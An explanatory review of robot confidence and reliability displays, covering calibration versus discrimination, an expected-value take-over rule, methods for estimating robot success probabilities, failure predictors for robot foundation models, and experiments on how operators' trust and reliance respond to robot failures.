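# Robot confidence, uncertainty and reliability displays and how operators rely on them

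## What is a robot confidence display, and what is an operator meant to do with it?

A robot confidence display is the part of a control interface that shows a human supervisor how much to rely on a robot. It may show how likely the robot is to succeed at its current task, how often it has succeeded before, how precisely it has located itself, or how well its sensors are working. Engineers have built such displays for remotely driven robots and partly automated vehicles, and similar ones for software that recommends decisions. Most of the research on how people use them comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Newer research in robotics and machine learning covers how to produce the numbers displayed.

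An operator is a person who drives, supervises or can take over from a machine. In a hypothetical case, an operator sits several kilometres from a damaged factory while a wheeled robot steers itself through the building to inspect it. The operator watches the robot's camera feed and can take the joystick at any moment, driving remotely through the robot's cameras (teleoperation), then hand control back. Driving by hand is difficult because the video lags and a second robot also needs watching. The first robot is approaching a corridor full of loose cables, and the corner of the screen shows a number, 72%. The operator has to decide whether to take over.

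That depends first on what the 72% measures. It could be the robot's overall reliability, the percentage of attempted corridors it got through. In that case the cables don't affect the number, which would be the same in an empty hallway.

The display could instead show the robot's confidence in its present action, which ought to drop as the cables come into view. This is still ambiguous, because being sure of the next movement is different from being likely to finish the job. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) studied robot controllers that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. They point out that such a controller may still give its next movement a high probability after an irreversible failure has made the task impossible. *CalVLA* (2026) starts from the same problem, noting that a robot can miss its grasp on an object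 and go on issuing confident commands with an empty gripper.

Some displays show uncertainty about the robot's position or surroundings, usually in metres or as shading on a map. An ellipse around the robot's icon might mean that the robot is somewhere inside it, and a grey patch might mark the floor behind a fallen cabinet that the laser scanner cannot reach. Neither is a probability of success. Half a metre of uncertainty about position hardly matters in a loading bay but matters a great deal in a doorway, so the operator has to work out what it means for the task. A warning of degraded sensing, such as dust on the lens or a weak radio link, takes even more interpretation because it gives a cause without the consequences. The warning also matters when the operator is driving, because the operator sees through the same lens.

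### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Any of these reports can change how the operator feels about the robot or what the operator does, and one can change without the other. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See that later work has relied on heavily, defines trust as an attitude, in which a person expects a machine or another person to help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the robot in charge or accepting its advice. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching modes and the operator's confidence in their own skill all affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator can trust the robot and still drive by hand because there is no time to engage the automation.

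Operators over-rely on a machine when they leave it in charge though they would do better themselves, and under-rely on it when they take over or refuse its help though the machine would do better. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse, and both terms are still used. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

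A display that simply made people trust the robot more would have helped in the paper mills but done harm on the ship. Higher trust is therefore not a success in itself, which is why Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust."

A second reason is that trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for observing whether people rely on a robot. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. Individual studies can even find the opposite of what the questionnaire would predict. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See recount, people whose questionnaire answers marked them as complacent about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while the others detected 18.7%. An experiment that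 finds higher trust scores after adding a display therefore doesn't establish whether anyone took over at a better moment.

### A robot can be perfectly calibrated and useless

Suppose the number on the screen does estimate the robot's chance of success. It can then be good or bad in two separate respects.

One is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual success. In Zollo and Zemel's notation, with C for the reported confidence and Y = 1 for a success, a perfectly calibrated robot satisfies

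P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c for every value c.

A robot's confidence reports are calibrated if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the occasions when it reports 80%. A second property, discrimination, is how well the reports separate the robot's successes from its failures.

A robot's confidence reports can be perfectly calibrated without helping the operator decide when to act. Suppose the factory route is divided into 100 stretches. The robot succeeds with probability 0.95 on 80 easy stretches and 0.50 on 20 hard ones, the corridors with cables, so its average is 0.86. If it reports 86% on every stretch, it is perfectly calibrated, because it succeeds on 86% of the occasions when it reports 86%. But the operator sees the same number in the empty hallway and among the cables, and can't tell from it when to act. If the robot instead reports 95% on the easy stretches and 50% on the hard ones, it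 is still calibrated, and the operator can see which stretches need attention.

A standard score for probability forecasts makes the difference visible. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a decomposition of it that dates from 1973:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

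Base-rate uncertainty depends only on how often success occurs overall. Resolution measures how far the actual success rates behind different reports spread around the average, so a forecaster who always reports the average has zero resolution. This literature calls the calibration term "reliability", which here does not mean how often a robot works. On the factory route, the base-rate uncertainty is 0.86 × 0.14, or 0.120. The robot that always reports 86% has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0.120. The robot that reports 95% or 50% also has no calibration error, but its resolution of 0.032 lowers its score to 0.088.

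The same thing happens with real estimators. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of predicting whether a simulated robot arm would complete its task. One method, which reported the average success rate every time, had the lowest calibration error, 0.017, compared with 0.062 for the method Huang and colleagues designed. They also measured how often a failed run received lower confidence than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The constant report scored 0.500, as any constant must, and their method scored 0.876. Ranking the methods by calibration error alone would therefore have selected the one that carries no information about individual runs. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that in language models, too, calibration and the ability to separate correct from incorrect answers were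 generally only weakly correlated, and in some cases hardly at all.

Discrimination also determines how much a handover helps. Huang and colleagues let an expert controller step in briefly on the 10% of 300 simulated runs that looked riskiest, and success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. Stepping in on a random 9% raised it only to 89.7%. The expert was another program, not a person, and the researchers chose the risky runs by looking back over each complete run, so a live system might do less well. But the two policies used almost the same amount of help, so the gap between them is still evidence that it matters which runs get help.

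### The take-over rule

How low does confidence have to fall before the operator should act? Write p for the robot's probability of success on the next stretch and q for the operator's. Let V be the value of succeeding rather than failing, and c the cost of taking over, in the same units. Leaving the robot in charge is worth pV on average, and taking over is worth qV − c. Taking over is the better choice when qV − c is greater than pV, that is, when

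p < q − c/V.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) derive this rule in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* for people who receive advice from a program. A correct decision scores 1, a mistake scores −β, and solving the problem unaided subtracts λ for effort. A person who is right with probability a should accept the advice when its confidence is at least a − λ/(1+β). Here 1+β corresponds to V, because a mistake both forfeits the reward and incurs the penalty. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) made a similar comparison earlier, in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*. They used expected values to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, given how often each misses them or raises false alarms.

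Back in the factory, let the operator succeed on any stretch with probability 0.95, and let taking over cost a tenth of what a success is worth, so that c/V = 0.1. The threshold is 0.85. Counting each success as 1, the expected results over the 100 stretches are these:

| What the operator does | Successes by the robot | Successes by the operator | Cost of taking over | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
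| Never takes over | 86 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| Takes over on the 20 hard stretches | 76 | 19 | 2 | 93 |
| Takes over on 20 stretches at random | 68.8 | 19 | 2 | 85.8 |
| Always drives | 0 | 95 | 10 | 85 |

An operator who knows only the average compares 0.86 with 0.85, never takes over, and nets 86. That is the right decision given what this operator knows. The additional 7 come entirely from seeing which stretches are hard.

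The operator who takes over at random relies on the robot on 80 stretches out of 100, exactly as often as the best-performing operator, but ends up slightly worse off than someone who never takes over. A study that counted only how often people took over could not distinguish the random operator from the best one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to do so. It defines over-reliance and under-reliance by looking at cases where the person and the machine would choose differently, and comparing how often the person follows the machine with how often an ideally rational person would. It then separates the value lost by following the machine too often or too seldom overall from the value lost by following it on the wrong occasions. Compared with an operator who can see which stretches are hard, the one who never takes over loses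 7 by relying on the robot too often, and the one who takes over at random loses 7.2 by relying on it on the wrong stretches.

Calibration also matters here because the rule compares the reported confidence with a fixed threshold of 85%. Suppose the robot reports 99% on easy stretches and 90% on hard ones. An operator who takes these numbers at face value lets the robot drive the whole route and nets 86. If the robot instead reports 80% and 35%, the same operator drives the whole route and nets 85. In both cases the reports separate easy stretches from hard ones perfectly, but the operator gains nothing from them, at least until they learn from experience to correct for the bias.

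Even a well-made confidence report is not always useful. If taking over carried a penalty of half the value of a success, the threshold would fall to 0.45, and the operator should leave the robot alone even among the cables. A report can improve the outcome only if the confidence it gives is sometimes on the opposite side of the threshold from the average.

Bansal and colleagues say the rule assumes that the confidence is accurate, and that the person believes it, picks the option with the higher expected value, and is equally skilled in every case. The last assumption seems the least likely to hold in teleoperation, because whatever makes a stretch hard for the robot may also make it hard for a human looking through the robot's camera. Whether to take over therefore depends on the operator's chance of success as well as the robot's. If dust in the air cuts the operator's chance on the hard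 stretches to 0.55, the threshold there drops to 0.45, and the robot, at 0.50, should keep driving.

People seem to make some version of this comparison. In experiments that John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could switch between manual and automatic control. Lee and See report that operators tended to choose manual control when they had high confidence in their own skill and low trust in the automation, and automatic control when their self-confidence was low. But Lewis, Sycara and Walker report in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that later work with a higher level of automation did not reproduce this pattern.

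Even when operators do make the comparison, they can badly misjudge their own ability. Lee and See describe a 1993 study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), people who were unsure of themselves accepted 39.8% of the recommendations from a program with a stated accuracy of 51%, while people who were sure of themselves accepted only 16.0% from a program with a stated accuracy of 80%. A display can correct an operator's estimate of p without correcting their estimate of q.

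## How does a robot work out how confident it should be?

The take-over rule depends on the robot's chance of success, which no sensor measures directly. The robot's software has to estimate it from something it can compute, such as how often a plan works in simulation or how closely the camera's view resembles the images the robot learned from. These methods go wrong in different circumstances, so the choice of method matters to the operator.

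### Simulating the plan

Some robots plan with an explicit model of their surroundings called a Markov decision process. It lists the situations the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability of each result, and a reward or penalty for each step. A program called a solver searches for the plan with the highest expected return, where the return is the total reward from a run. Because the model includes chance events, simulated runs of the same plan can end differently, and a few hundred runs give a distribution of returns.

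Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, turn such simulations into a self-assessment called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It has five factors, each with its own score:

- outcome assessment: whether the plan is likely to achieve enough
- solver quality: whether the solver found a good plan
- model quality: whether the model matches reality
- alignment quality: whether the task as programmed is the task the user wants done
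- past experience: how similar tasks went before

In the running example, a truck delivers doughnuts across a road network while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. A dispatcher who knows little about the software has to decide whether to send the truck.

Outcome assessment starts from the lowest return the user would accept, z*. Let f(z) be the simulated distribution of returns. The average surplus above the minimum, U, and the average shortfall below it, L, are

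U = ∫ (z − z*) f(z) dz, taken over returns above z*

L = ∫ (z* − z) f(z) dz, taken over returns below z*

and the score is

outcome assessment = (Uᵏ − Lᵏ) / (Uᵏ + Lᵏ).

The constant k sets how steeply the score changes around zero. With k = 1, the score is (U − L)/(U + L). It is 1 if every simulated run clears the minimum and −1 if every run falls short.

In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) used this score for a simulated robot crossing a grid. The robot lost 1 point for each move, gained 100 for reaching the goal and lost 100 for driving into a crater. They ran 100 simulations per task, set the minimum return at 0, and converted the score into one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good".

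Suppose that 80 of the 100 runs reach the goal in 20 moves, for a return of 80, and the other 20 end in a crater on the tenth move, for a return of −110. Then U = 0.8 × 80 = 64 and L = 0.2 × 110 = 22, so the score is 42/86, or 0.49, which is "good" on Conlon and colleagues' scale. If the user instead demands a return of at least 50, U falls to 24 and L rises to 32. The score drops to −0.14, or "fair", although the robot and the plan are the same.

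Anyone who reads the score as a chance of success will be misled. The plan in the second case is rated "fair", which Conlon and colleagues defined as an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations, but it clears the minimum in 80% of runs. A plan that will probably fall short can also score well. If it has a 10% chance of beating the minimum by 45 points and a 90% chance of missing it by 1 point, then U = 4.5 and L = 0.9, and it scores 0.67, which is "good". Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different mixtures of gains and losses can produce the same score. They also describe a variant that counts only the odds of clearing the minimum, which seems safer when an operator mainly wants to know whether the robot will succeed.

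Solver quality compares the returns from the robot's own solver with those from a slower, more trusted one. The score is needed because exact planning takes too long on large problems, so most robots use an approximate plan. Running the trusted solver on every new task would lose the time saved by approximating, so Israelsen and colleagues trained neural networks on 341 random road networks to predict how well that solver would do. A score of 1 means the two solvers are equally good, and scores near 0 mean the robot's own is much worse. A solver that looked ten moves ahead matched the trusted one on a network of 13 intersections but did much worse on a network of 45.

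Without the solver score, a dispatcher could misread the outcome score. On a road network with several escape routes, the truck's outcome score was −1 because the solver had stopped before finishing its plan. The dispatcher should respond by giving the solver more computing time, but should cancel the delivery if the roads themselves are the problem.

Israelsen and colleagues give working computations only for these two factors, and both assume the model is accurate. If the gang starts lying in ambush and the model does not include ambushes, the simulations will leave them out too. The truck could then report an outcome assessment of 1 as it drives into an ambush, and only a record of earlier deliveries would give a reason for doubt. Model quality would measure how well the robot's logged experience fits the model's predictions. Engineers cannot measure this before the first run in a new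 place unless they substitute some other check. Alignment quality is even harder to measure, because nobody has a general test of whether a set of states and rewards captures what a user wants. Past experience could draw on other tasks and other robots.

### Reading confidence from neural networks

Many newer robots have no explicit model to simulate. A robot foundation model is a large neural network, trained on many tasks, that turns camera images and written instructions directly into movements. Any confidence estimate has to come from the network itself or from a second program that monitors it.

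The easiest confidence figure to compute is the probability that a network assigns to its own answer. A network that recognises what lies ahead of a robot produces a score for each possible category. A function called softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results add up to 1. Scores of 5 for "clear floor", 2 for "cable" and 1 for "puddle" become 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Some robot foundation models choose movements the same way, with a separate set of probabilities for each of seven dimensions of movement, such as the rotation of the wrist or the opening of the gripper. Zollo and Zemel average the seven winning probabilities to get one confidence figure. This takes almost no computation, but the model is trained to produce these probabilities only for the next movement.

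Another approach is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. Engineers call the group an ensemble. If network i gives probability pᵢ and the average is p̄, the total uncertainty splits into two parts:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

Suppose five networks each estimate the probability that a door will open. If all five give 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.25 and the variance between the networks is zero. They agree that the door opens half the time, and more training data would probably not change that. If two give 1, one gives 0.5 and two give 0, the average is still 0.5, but variance between the networks accounts for 0.20 of the 0.25. The training data did not settle the answer, which often happens when a door is unlike any in the data. An operator who sees only "50%" cannot distinguish these cases.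 Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Running several copies of a model with billions of parameters takes a lot of computing power, so researchers use substitutes. *SAFE* (2025) drew ten possible movements from a single model at each step and measured how much they differed. Zollo and Zemel reworded the instruction 20 times and averaged the resulting confidence, which cut calibration error by up to about 40% for one model. Both methods show how unstable one model's output is, but they can't show what a differently trained model would have done.

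A third kind of program compares the robot's present situation with its training data. The simplest version records the network's internal activity during successful runs and measures how far the current activity is from the nearest recorded example. Huang and colleagues instead label each moment of a successful demonstration with a random string of +1s and −1s, then train a small network to predict the string from the robot's internal activity. Because the strings are random, the best prediction for a situation that occurs many times is the average of its strings, which is close to zero. For a situation that occurs only once, the network can reproduce the string exactly. After n occurrences, the expected squared output per digit is 1/n, so a large output indicates a rare situation. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign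 after it.

Finally, engineers can train a program to predict success or failure directly. The detector in *SAFE* reads the robot model's internal activity and produces a failure score at every step. It learns from complete runs marked as successes or failures, so nobody has to identify when a failed run went wrong. Training requires examples of failure, which *CalVLA* notes can be costly or dangerous to collect on a physical robot.

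### Measuring calibration error

Whatever their source, confidence reports need checking against outcomes. If a robot reports 90% before each of 100 runs and completes 70 of them, the gap is 20 percentage points and the robot is overconfident. Real reports vary from run to run, so researchers sort runs by reported confidence, divide them into groups, and average the gaps in proportion to group size. The result is the expected calibration error:

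ECE = Σ (runs in group / all runs) × |success rate in group − average confidence in group|.

Suppose the same robot reports 60% on another 100 runs and completes 55. The gap for these runs is 5 points, and the error over all 200 runs is 12.5 points, usually written 0.125.

The measure needs many runs. Zollo and Zemel divided 500 simulated runs per set of tasks into 12 groups of about 42. With 42 runs and a true success rate of 80%, the observed rate differs from the true rate by about 5 percentage points on average through chance alone. Tests on physical robots are smaller. Huang and colleagues report an average error of 0.10 over 151 runs of a robot arm, with errors ranging from 0.05 for putting a toy duck in a cooker to 0.16 for folding a towel. With about 50 runs per task, some of that difference may be due to chance.

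Engineers can often correct a miscalibrated report without retraining the robot. Platt scaling replaces a raw score s with

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β)),

and chooses α and β to fit a set of runs with known outcomes. With a positive α the correction preserves the order of the scores, so it can improve calibration but leaves discrimination as it was. It also depends on having labelled runs from the right conditions. Huang and colleagues obtained errors of only 0.02 to 0.04 on simulated tasks with altered objects, layouts, lighting and camera positions. But they had first refitted α and β on labelled runs from each altered set. An operator sending a robot into an unfamiliar building has no such runs, and the reports there could be much further off.

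### Asking for help when several actions remain plausible

In 2023 Ren and colleagues introduced KnowNo, a method for getting robots that plan with a language model to ask for help when their instructions are ambiguous. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that produces a list of plausible answers guaranteed to include the correct one with at least a chosen probability.

Suppose an operator tells a robot to put the drill away, and the workshop has four places where it might go. Engineers have already collected 99 instructions with known right actions and recorded the probability the planner gave each right action. To get a 90% guarantee, they sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th, which in this example is 0.25. For the new instruction, the robot keeps every action the planner gives a probability of at least 0.25. If the four places get 0.90, 0.05,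 0.03 and 0.02, only one remains and the robot acts. If they get 0.55, 0.35, 0.07 and 0.03, two remain and the robot asks which one the operator meant.

The list is guaranteed to include the right action for at least 90% of new instructions, even if the planner's probabilities aren't calibrated. Poor probabilities make the lists longer, so the robot asks more often. The guarantee does require exchangeability, which means roughly that the new instructions come from the same mixture as the 99 old ones. A different workshop, or an operator who phrases things differently, can break that assumption without any sign on the screen.

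Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average across instructions. A robot would meet it if its list always contained the right action for the easiest 80% of instructions but only half the time for the rest. The guarantee also covers only the choice of action, so the robot may choose correctly and still drop the drill.

The same technique can set the threshold for a failure alarm. *SAFE* calibrates the threshold on successful runs so that at most a chosen share of future successes, say 10%, will set off the alarm. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many failures the alarm will catch. It also does not mean that an alarm is right 90% of the time. If a robot succeeds in 95 runs out of 100, a 10% false-alarm rate gives about 9.5 false alarms. Even if the system also caught all five failures, only about a third of its alarms would be correct.

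### How accurate are failure predictors for robot foundation models?

*SAFE* provides the most useful comparison because it tested several kinds of estimate on the same simulated tasks. The score is how often a failed run got a higher risk estimate than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Each range covers several versions of a method.

| Source of the estimate | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
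|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the chosen movements | 0.48–0.56 | 0.54–0.62 |
| Distance from training data | 0.64–0.81 | 0.58–0.74 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled movements | 0.60–0.71 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Learned failure predictor | 0.81–0.82 | 0.77–0.78 |

The movement probabilities were available for only two of the four combinations of robot model and benchmark, but the learned predictor also averaged 0.77 to 0.78 on those two. The probabilities a model already produces are therefore the weakest guide to whether it will fail. The scores of detectors based on distance from the training data fell the most on new tasks, probably because a new task differs from that data whether or not the robot is failing at it. Even the best score on new tasks, 0.78, means the predictor ranked a failed and a successful run in the wrong order more than one time in five.

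A model's own probabilities can be trained to track outcomes. In *CalVLA*, one robot model's movement probabilities scored 0.45 at ranking failures, slightly worse than chance. Further training, which rewarded higher confidence on successful runs than on failed ones, raised the score to 0.74. But it also changed the robot's movements, and average task success fell from 58% to 55%. A simple separate predictor that left the robot unchanged scored 0.64, and with 100 test runs the difference between the two methods was statistically inconclusive. On this evidence, the separate predictor may well be the better choice.

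Results on physical robots are less encouraging. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure alarms on a robot arm facing new objects, new tasks, clutter and changed lighting. It rated each alarm by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. With the robot model π0, the detector from *SAFE* scored 0.41. The *SAFECAST* version, also trained and calibrated on runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions, scored 0.54. An alarm that sounded on every run would have scored 0.73, since more than half the runs failed. With another model, π0-FAST, the *SAFE* detector scored 0.75 and the *SAFECAST* version 0.81, against 0.77 for the constant alarm. The detectors' scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. Still, an operator could not have relied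 on either detector to watch the π0 robot.

### High confidence in unfamiliar conditions

A robot is most likely to mislead an operator when it reports high confidence in a situation it was never prepared for. Zollo and Zemel note that neural networks tend to be less well calibrated when their task differs from their training. This is partly because softmax divides 100% among the categories a network was trained to recognize. Something that belongs to none of them still receives probabilities that add up to 100%, and one category may get nearly all of it.

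*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) showed that a robot can become certain of the wrong goal when a person wants one it doesn't know about. The study used a simulated robot arm under shared autonomy, which blends a person's commands with the robot's own decisions. The robot inferred from the person's commands which of its known goals they wanted. When the researchers steered towards a goal it didn't know, its estimated probability for one of the known goals quickly rose to 1. A robot that shared control according to that probability would then have left the person with no control.

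Suppose the person's movements would have a one-in-a-million chance if they wanted goal A and a one-in-a-hundred-million chance if they wanted goal B. Neither goal explains the movements well, but A explains them a hundred times better, so it gets 99% of the total probability. Zurek and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring each goal's fit separately. They compared the cost of the person's path so far, plus the best way of finishing it, with the cost of the best direct route to that goal. The fit stayed low for every known goal, and the robot left the person in full control.

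A robot that often succeeds can also be highly confident when it fails. After Huang and colleagues recalibrated their estimator for altered conditions, one robot model still succeeded often under changed lighting but scored poorly on a measure that penalises a failure reported at 99% confidence almost seven times as heavily as one reported at 50%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a few highly confident failures account for the poor score. An average calibration error could easily obscure these failures, and an operator who had just watched a long run of successes could easily overlook them.

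## What do operators conclude from failures alone, and does it matter when the failures come?

Many robots don't report their confidence, so operators have to judge a robot's reliability by watching it. They must decide how much weight to give each mistake when predicting the next. Much of the evidence on how people do this in teleoperation comes from a single obstacle course, which a team from the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University designed so that a real robot would fail at moments the researchers chose.

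### The slalom course

The team describes the course in a chapter of *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems*, edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues (2016). Five boxes stood about 2.7 metres apart in the hallway of a public building. Operators drove a wheeled robot using its cameras and had to pass each box on the correct side. The gaps were about 0.9 metres wide and the robot about 0.7, so steering by hand was difficult. Each run covered about 61 metres and included three U-turns.

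The boxes carried barcodes and text labels showing the route (left, right or U-turn). The researchers told operators that the robot read the barcodes to find its way and might sometimes misread them. In fact the robot followed a stored route, and the researchers had decided in advance where it would go wrong. The screen displayed the direction the robot had supposedly read. An attentive operator could compare this with the label and step in before the robot turned, which is easier than anticipating most real failures.

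Operators could switch between two levels of autonomy as often as they liked. In the fully autonomous mode, the robot ignored the operator's gamepad and drove itself. In the robot-assisted mode, the operator did most of the steering and could easily override the robot's contribution. Neither mode was on at the start, so everyone had to choose one. The top speed in both modes was about 0.12 metres per second.

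Besides steering, operators had to find four wall labels that represented victims and press a button whenever a carbon dioxide or temperature reading crossed a threshold. The researchers had made up the readings to add to the workload. These extra tasks made it tempting to let the robot steer itself.

The pay scheme made that risky. Operators earned $10 for taking part and up to $10 each for performance and speed. They lost 20 points out of 100 for passing a box on the wrong side, whichever mode the robot was in, and 10 for missing a victim. They needed at least 50 points to qualify for the speed bonus, so three wrong turns in a run disqualified them. Wrong turns after the first also added time to the run, starting at 60 seconds and doubling with each further mistake.

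After two practice runs, each operator drove five runs that counted. The robot was reliable throughout the first. The other four came in an order that varied between operators, with a different reliability pattern in each:

- A: reliable throughout
- B: unreliable early in the run
- C: unreliable in the middle
- D: unreliable late in the run

The unreliable stretch covered about a third of the course, or nearly three minutes at top speed. Even pattern B began with a reliable stretch. An "early" failure therefore came early in a run, but by then the operator had already watched the robot complete at least one whole run reliably.

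### How operators responded to the failures

The first results came from Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*. Operators answered trust questionnaires after each run. Drops in reliability affected their trust, when and how often they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. A regression analysis, which estimates how strongly each of several factors is associated with an outcome, linked trust more closely to the operators' own actions than to the robot's performance.

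The robot's mistakes may have changed how operators rated themselves because the points came off the operator's score, and the operator could have prevented the mistake by checking the label. A failure should lower the operator's estimate of the robot's chance of success. Under the take-over rule, if it lowers their estimate of their own chance by as much, they have no more reason to take over than before. It is unclear how often this happens. Lewis and colleagues cite two studies of automation in which changes in reliability left operators' self-confidence intact.

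Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, went back to the 2012 data to find out what prompted operators to switch modes. After every wrong turn, an audio message had announced the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty. If operators mostly switched in reaction to these warnings, many switches should have come straight after one. Few did:

| When the robot was unreliable | Mode switches | Switches that followed a warning |
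|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| Middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

Some of the other 90% may also have been related to failures. An operator who saw the wrong direction on the screen and took over in time would have heard no warning, so both the takeover and the later switch back to autonomy would count as unprompted. Operators may also have switched for unrelated reasons, such as a tight gap or a search for victims, and the counts don't separate these cases.

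Among operators who switched after a warning, those who had accumulated more warnings beforehand reported lower trust (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run in the fully autonomous mode (0.42) and took longer to respond to the latest warning (0.475). Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that people faced with repeated failures can't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settle for the mode that takes less effort.

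A simpler explanation for the link with autonomy is that relying on the robot may have caused the warnings, rather than the other way round. An operator who leaves the robot in charge during an unreliable stretch is exposed to more wrong turns, and each one produces a warning. The researchers also reset the warning count to zero whenever the operator switched modes, so people who seldom switched were bound to accumulate more. Even so, the operators who trusted the robot less were not the ones who used it less, so a robot that estimated trust from reliance alone would have estimated theirs incorrectly.

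How fast operators reacted to early failures is harder to establish. Kaniarasu and colleagues cite the 2012 analysis as finding that operators took twice as long to switch away from autonomy when the drop came in the middle of a run as when it came early. But from the switches that followed warnings, they conclude that people took longer to recognise an early drop. The longest delays seem to have been for switches *into* autonomy, and because operators making those switches were not taking over after a failure, these delays are little guide to how fast anyone recognised one. The average delay across both directions was also longer for early drops, but the difference was not statistically significant and came from at most 39 switches. The 2012 finding is about switches away from autonomy, and it suggests that early drops led operators to take over sooner. Desai and colleagues themselves summarise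 the result only as an effect on the timing of switches.

### Asking about trust during the run

A questionnaire at the end of a run gives one rating for about ten minutes in which the robot may have gone from reliable to unreliable and back. In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) therefore also asked operators every 25 seconds, while they were driving, whether their trust in the robot had increased, decreased or stayed the same. This question replaced the gas and temperature task.

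The researchers plotted the answers as a curve and measured the area under it. A simple version adds 1 to a running total for "increased" and subtracts 1 for "decreased". With aₖ for the answer to prompt k, the level of trust after prompt k is

Tₖ = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ,

and the area is the sum of these levels over the run, multiplied by the 25 seconds between prompts. A run at top speed has about 20 prompts. Suppose that an operator loses trust at the same rate in two runs, but the failures come early in one and late in the other:

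| | Early failures | Late failures |
|---|---|---|
| "Decreased" at prompts | 5, 6, 7 | 15, 16, 17 |
| "Increased" at prompts | 14, 17 | 20 |
| Level at the end | −1 | −2 |
| Sum of levels over the run | −34 | −14 |

Late failures would appear more harmful in an end-of-run rating that reflected the final level of trust, but early failures would appear more harmful when measured by the area under the trust curve, because the operator distrusted the robot for longer.

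The real measures differed in the same way. Ratings on the end-of-run questionnaire fell most after middle or late drops, while reports during the run showed a loss of trust after early drops that the questionnaire had masked. Desai and colleagues point to the primacy-recency effect, the tendency to remember the beginning and end better than the middle. An operator whose robot failed early had watched it work well for several minutes before answering the questionnaire, whereas failures from a late drop were still fresh in memory.

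Early failures reduce the area more than late ones partly because of how it is calculated. A "decreased" at prompt 5 lowers the total at that prompt and the 15 after it, but one at prompt 15 lowers it at only six prompts. An operator who never regained any trust would therefore score worse after early failures even if every failure did the same damage. To show that timing itself matters, the researchers would need to find that people lose trust faster or recover it more slowly after an early drop. The team's chapter in Mittu and colleagues reports both effects, with early drops affecting trust more immediately and also holding back its recovery for the rest of the run.

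Desai and colleagues also found that trust has inertia, meaning it lags behind changes in the robot's behaviour. Suppose that trust runs from 0 to 1 and moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each success and a fifth of the way towards 0 after each failure. If an operator's trust starts at 1, three failures reduce it to 0.51, and three successes then raise it only to 0.75. After ten more successes, it is about 0.97, and the failures have almost no remaining effect.

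This simple model can explain why recent failures strongly affect a final rating. It can't explain why early failures would slow the recovery, because it treats every success alike. Early failures would have that effect only if they changed how people interpret what comes next. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes* (2024) suggests one way this might happen. People in the study watched a simulated robot and judged its reliability before they had seen enough to be confident. An operator who has already decided that the robot is unreliable may dismiss the next few successes as luck.

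Asking operators about their trust every 25 seconds may make them think about it more than they otherwise would. *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (2024) used a less intrusive method. People commanding a robot arm on a simulated space station had a trust slider beside the video and could move it whenever they liked. But when the slider stays still, the operator's trust may be steady or they may be too busy to touch it.

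### Lower trust did not reliably change who drove

The loss of trust after early drops in reliability had less effect on reliance. In their chapter in Mittu and colleagues, the team says the effect on other outcomes was less noticeable because the course required people to use the autonomous mode for most of the run. More generally, they found no direct correlation between trust and control allocation, which they contrast with earlier research on automation. They expect early failures to also change how people use a robot when driving by hand is a more realistic option, but the slalom experiments did not test this.

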